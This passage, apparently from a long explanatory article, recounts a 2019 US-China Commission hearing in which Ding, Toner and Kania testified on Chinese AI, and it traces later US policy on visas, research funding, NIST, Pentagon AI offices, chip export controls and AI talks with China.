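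Kania replied that the Chinese government was launching its own platforms for medical AI, self-driving cars and smart cities. Chinese companies now release the best open-weight models, and if developers around the world build on them, those companies may gain the kind of influence that Toner credited to Google and Facebook.

Commissioner Kamphausen doubted that the strength of these companies was American strength, because they were global businesses with headquarters in the United States, not national champions like China's. Toner answered that they owed their success to the American commercial and political environment, and that many of them worked with the government. She added that the United States could best benefit from them by holding firm to values their employees shared. Her answer explains why such companies start in America, but not why the benefits would stay there, and Toner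 herself described Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as one of the best in China.

### Whether there was a race

In their 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding warned against zero-sum thinking about AI. Toner took a similar view in her testimony, describing joint research as a contribution to a global commons. But she also told the commissioners that the main concern should be "long-term sustainable advantages" over China, and CSET presented her recommendations as ways to strengthen the American competitive advantage. She and the more worried commissioners had much the same aim and disagreed mostly about how to achieve it.

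Commissioner Lee asked whether there was an inflection point, and whether the United States would recognize it or "wake up one day" to find it was too late. Toner said there might not be one. She thought of AI as the next wave of software, and software had changed society and warfare enormously without a single turning point. In her view, the Pentagon's most important AI problem was the dull one of how it bought software and stored data.

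Ding thought sudden jumps were possible in research. He cited image recognition, where accuracy rose from about 80 percent to above 90 percent when deep neural networks arrived. The economic effects could still take decades, as they had with the steam engine and electricity. Wiblin and Harris (2019) also used electricity as a comparison in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, noting that it transformed American and British life between 1870 and 1950. Kania thought talent was the critical thing to watch.

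Commissioner McDevitt asked what the United States could learn from its response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Ding said Americans may have overestimated Soviet technology, and that their response perhaps increased the risk of war. The response also produced the agency that became DARPA, which he considered a lasting American advantage. Toner said she had little to add. Kania said China had arguably had more of a Sputnik moment than the United States, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

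In January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen revived the comparison by calling DeepSeek's new model "AI's Sputnik moment." Toner disagreed, telling Fortune that DeepSeek was "a fast follower, not leading the pack."

By then, the idea of a race had taken hold in Washington. In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the AI Race," and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticized the plan for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. Toner's center, CSET, may have contributed to this thinking. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names it among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's strategy of using chips to slow China down.

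Toner has also become more concerned about a sudden change. In her 2026 testimony she described the fear that AI could speed up AI research into a runaway "intelligence explosion," the kind of inflection point she had doubted in 2019. She asked for more information from companies so that this could not happen in secret. At the same hearing, CSET (2026) reported, she told Senator Josh Hawley that as things stood, the winner of any US-China race would be "the AI." She still thought it very important for the American industry to stay ahead.

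### The dispute over Xinjiang

Xinjiang is a region in northwest China where the government was detaining large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Sacks said estimates of how many people the surveillance and detention affected ranged from hundreds of thousands to more than a million. Sacks also said the authorities were using facial recognition, biometric scans and devices that searched phones for encrypted chats. Lewis asked the panel whether this should affect American cooperation with China on AI.

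Toner, who had called the abuses "atrocities" in her opening statement, thought people had slightly overstated AI's role in them. She said the Chinese Communist Party wanted the world to believe it had extremely sophisticated technology, but many of its methods were not sophisticated at all. She argued that the abuses were happening because the party was willing to carry them out, so the United States should condemn or sanction the abuses themselves. She also worried about how researchers would react, expecting them to support measures that were clearly about human rights, but perhaps not measures whose motive was unclear.

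Near the end of the panel, Fiedler returned to the subject and asked whether Toner would bar American companies from investing in Chinese companies that helped to surveil and oppress people in Xinjiang. She said this was certainly worth considering, but that she didn't know enough to give a clear yes or no. Fiedler said he had been having this discussion for 20 years. He said everyone could see that a cattle prod should be sanctioned, but when the harm was less direct, people came up with intellectual arguments that did nothing for the victims. If American money was behind a facial recognition company that dominated Xinjiang, he said, it should stop. Toner then restated her answer, saying an investment ban should "probably be at the top of the list" of possible responses.

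Kania said she disagreed slightly with Toner and considered surveillance technologies "really at the heart" of the repression. She said the systems caused real fear even where they were incomplete, and she had heard from a Human Rights Watch activist that people in Xinjiang were afraid to speak.

Toner was explaining why the repression happened, while Kania was explaining how it worked. Taking away the cameras would not change the party's intentions, but the party would still need some way to watch millions of people. Kania's point about fear holds even if Toner was right that the party exaggerated its technology, because people who believe a camera can recognize them will act as if it can. Sacks, whose view was closer to Kania's, cited reports that China might be using AI to pick out Uyghur faces. She wanted international standards for judging whether seemingly harmless joint research could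 contribute to such abuses.

In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said that human rights abuses often involve image and speech recognition, which don't need huge clusters of advanced chips. Controls on those chips are therefore a poor way to prevent such abuses. The investment ban that Fiedler proposed would at least target the companies selling the surveillance systems.

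## What the witnesses recommended and what was done

The witnesses' recommendations were mostly about the United States, whereas Fiedler's investment ban targeted Chinese companies. Commissioner Lee described two paths, cracking down on China or building up the United States, and all three witnesses leaned toward the second. The table gives the main proposals in their statements to the Commission.

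| Subject | Ding | Toner | Kania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | No specific proposal | Lift limits on H-1B work visas or green cards for AI workers, and give students a clear path to permanent residence | Stay open to immigration, perhaps with fast-track citizenship, and fund scholarships |
| Research | Partnerships that turn research into products | More money for basic AI research, for example through the National Science Foundation | More money for basic research, perhaps at Cold War levels |
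| Expertise | Revive the Office of Technology Assessment | Fund the standards institute's work on AI | A board of scientists to advise on disputed research partnerships |
| Military | A Pentagon loan office for risky startups | No specific proposal | Full funding for the Joint AI Center, and changes to how the military hires and trains |
| Restrictions | No new ones | Narrow ones, with the reasons explained | Stronger enforcement against technology theft, with legal safeguards |
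| Safety | Plan for accidents and loss of control | No specific proposal | Talks with China on AI safety and security |

### Where the witnesses differed

Ding was the most reluctant to recommend anything. He called the status quo "a defensible policy option" because the United States was already ahead, and warned that even popular measures could backfire. As an example, he cited Michael Teitelbaum's work on earlier American drives to train more scientists and engineers. Teitelbaum argued that these drives created booms that soon turned to busts, leaving many people without career prospects and putting younger scientists off the field.

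Teitelbaum's objection is a problem for Kania's proposals, which included scholarships in priority subjects and a surge of science funding. At its peak in the 1960s, federal research spending was nearly 2 percent of the economy, about three times its share in 2019. The objection applies less to Toner's visa proposals, because many of the people she wanted to keep had already trained in the United States and wanted to work there.

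Toner said the federal government had made no major effort to strengthen basic AI research during the current wave of progress, while China and many other countries had. Ding's figures suggested a smaller gap: the US government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and China's industry ministry planned to spend $950 million a year on strategic AI projects. The figures cover different kinds of work, and Ding thought corporate spending far exceeded both. The case for more federal money therefore depends on whether companies neglect the basic research that Toner called the backbone of the American advantage.

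Ding focused more on the stage after research, which investors call the "valley of death," when a promising idea needs money to become a product. Neurala, a startup working on smart drones, couldn't attract investment from the US military, so it turned to an investment firm backed by a state-run Chinese company. The US government usually responded to such deals by scrutinizing them. Ding wanted the Pentagon to offer startups an alternative through a loan office modeled on the Energy Department's.

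Kania made the most recommendations and was the only witness to discuss the first of Lee's paths at length. She wanted the government to identify business incubators and recruiters with links to the Chinese state, monitor them, and make them register as foreign agents where the law required it. Zhongguancun, Beijing's high-tech district, had opened innovation centers in Silicon Valley in 2016 and Boston in 2018. She also proposed reviewing research partnerships that took money from foreign militaries, governments or state-supported companies, and forming a working group with close allies to share information about theft.

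But Kania also asked for due process for students and scientists under suspicion, and for an independent assessment of past cases in which the authorities had charged innocent people. Like Toner, she thought officials should tell universities more about the risks. Toner wanted the government to inform researchers rather than restrict them wherever possible. She saw restrictions mainly as a harm to minimize, while Kania saw careful enforcement as a normal part of the competition.

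Toner also considered influence over technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, had just asked the public for advice on AI. Chinese organizations had published a long paper on AI standards in January 2018 and presented it that April to an international standards committee meeting in Beijing. Toner thought these efforts were still mostly statements of ethical principle, far from detailed technical rules. She saw an opening for Americans to endorse the principles and then point out where China's conduct didn't match them.

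### The Commission's 2019 report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019) listed the hearing among eight it had held that year. In its annual report, released on November 14, the Commission took a view of Chinese AI closer to Kania's than to Ding's. TechNode (2019) reported that, according to the Commission, Chinese military strategists saw AI as a "breakout technology" that could help them exploit American vulnerabilities. The breadth and secrecy of military-civil fusion also worried the Commission.

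The Commission's recommendations on emerging technology drew on both of Lee's paths. It asked Congress to create a higher education advisory board under the FBI, where universities and federal agencies could discuss threats to research. Kania had suggested bringing back a similar FBI board. The Commission also proposed that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, assess the risk of China using students and researchers to take American research unlawfully, and examine how well visa screening worked.

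To build up US capability, the Commission proposed extending the research tax credit to the early deployment of new products, a different way to address the "valley of death" that Ding described. Like Toner, it took up standards, but it asked for a study of Chinese influence in standards bodies rather than more money for NIST. These recommendations did not include Toner's visa reforms or Ding's proposals for a technology assessment office and Pentagon loans.

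Other people were already campaigning for many of the witnesses' proposals in 2019, so the hearing may not have influenced the government when it later adopted similar measures.

### Visas

Toner's first recommendation has fared worst. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that supported military-civil fusion, and President Biden kept the ban. In principle, the ban resembled the screening Toner had told Borgeas was probably justified. But so many Chinese universities are involved in military-civil fusion that the ban's effect depended heavily on how officials defined a tie.

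Congress came close to adopting one of her reforms in 2022. The House passed a bill that would have exempted foreigners with advanced science degrees from the limits on green cards, but Congress left the exemption out of the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act. The main annual limit on new H-1B visas stayed at 85,000.

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, initially for a year. The immigration service then clarified that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from a student visa. That spared many of the graduates Toner was most concerned about, but American companies still had to pay the fee to hire an engineer directly from Bangalore or Toronto. Big AI companies can pay it more easily than startups or universities.

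### Standards, research money and technology assessment

NIST greatly expanded its work on AI after 2019. Congress told it to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published a voluntary one in January 2023. Later that year the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a larger national security role.

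The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $81 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years, but an authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress must vote on the actual money each year. For 2024 the ceiling was about $15.6 billion, and Congress provided about $9 billion. The White House then proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress refused and approved about $8.75 billion. Toner did get a new federal program, since the foundation began funding a network of AI research institutes in 2020, but the foundation's overall budget didn't grow as the law had authorized.

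Ding wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it from 1972 to 1995 on subjects including Soviet and Japanese technology, because he thought any AI policy would need a balanced account of where each country stood. Two House members had asked for its revival that April, and the House Appropriations Committee included $6 million for it in a 2019 spending bill, but the full House never passed that bill. Congress relied instead on the GAO, which had opened a larger science and technology team in January 2019.

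NIST ended up doing part of the work Ding had in mind. In September 2025 its AI center made the kind of specific comparison he had asked for, and judged DeepSeek's models to be behind American ones on performance and security. Unlike the old office, which worked for Congress, the center belongs to the executive branch, whose policies Congress may want to question.

### The Pentagon

The Pentagon created the Joint AI Center in 2018 to speed up its use of AI. In 2022 it merged the center with its chief data officer's staff and a team of software specialists to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office was responsible for both AI and the data problems Toner had complained about. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under its head of research and engineering, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

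The Pentagon later came closer to Ding's proposal for a loan office. It created the Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022, and Congress gave the office power to lend a year later. The office's first loan program, which opened in 2024, offered loans of $10 million to $150 million for manufacturing equipment. Such loans are of little use to a software startup with no factory. One of the early loans, for $150 million, went to MP Materials, a rare earths mining company. The Pentagon was making loans, as Ding had recommended, but mostly to secure supply chains rather than to fund the "high-risk, high-reward startups" he had described.

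Kania's request for an independent assessment of wrongful cases was only partly met, through an internal Justice Department review. In 2022, after the review, the department ended its China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that had brought several failed cases against academics. The department's national security chief said the program had created a harmful perception of bias, but defended the prosecutors' motives.

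### Controls on AI chips

None of the three witnesses recommended controls on AI chips, which became the most important American policy on Chinese AI. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and it generally denied the licenses. A year later it tightened the limits because Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that Chinese customers could still buy.

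The semiconductor controls were meant to do more than prevent theft. A former Joint AI Center official, now at the think tank CSIS, told the Commission in 2023 that the United States and its allies were using them to influence how China's AI sector developed. This was much more ambitious than any of the "carefully calibrated" countermeasures Kania had proposed.

The second Trump administration has treated the controls as more negotiable. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but it reversed the ban in July and then asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. The next month the Commerce Department said it would review applications for chips of that class case by case, while keeping stricter limits on Nvidia's newest ones. The security reasoning behind these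 terms is hard to see, because a company's payment to the Treasury doesn't affect what a Chinese buyer does with a chip.

### The Commission's later advice

The Commission has moved toward stronger measures on both of Lee's paths. In 2023 it recommended changes to export controls and investment restrictions to stop military-civil fusion from drawing on American technology. JD Supra warned companies that the proposals could lead to more enforcement and fewer licenses.

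According to SpaceNews, the Commission's 2024 report called for urgent action against China's progress in AI and other technologies, which the Commission attributed largely to state investment and "techno-nationalist" strategies. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that could match or exceed people at every mental task. The Commission wanted the government to give AI, cloud computing and data center companies long-term contracts and funding.

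Toner had warned against copying nuclear policy when restricting AI research, which is not what the Commission proposed. It wanted to copy the scale and urgency of the Manhattan Project, with private companies doing much of the work. But unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, who knew what kind of weapon they were trying to build, AI researchers still disagree about what would count as general intelligence, so Congress would have had trouble telling whether the program had succeeded. Ding had advised in 2019 that supremacy over China should not be the only goal.

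In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to speed up scientific research by applying AI to the government's data, not to build general intelligence.

The Commission's next report put more weight on enforcement. The Commission recommended that a single agency handle export controls and sanctions, with its own intelligence and close contact with industry (Lokmat Times, *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*). It argued that divided oversight had made it easier for China and Russia to evade American rules. Another recommendation, on advanced technologies including AI, is classified.

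### Accidents and talks with China

Ding worried that software in weapons and computer security was growing more complex and developing faster than the means of controlling it. He wanted American agencies to include accidents and loss of control in their war games, defense reviews and intelligence assessments. Kania feared that an arms race would lead both militaries to put speed ahead of safety, and hoped officials from the two countries could discuss this.

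American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no means of verification, and neither side had said it planned to give AI that control. But it was a concrete result of the kind of dialogue Kania had recommended.

In the United States, much of the attention to accidents has shifted to the companies that build the models. Several American companies made voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reported a White House statement that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Those commitments are also voluntary, and they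 leave Ding's original request for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to carry out, which would require those agencies to plan for the failure of systems they had chosen to use.
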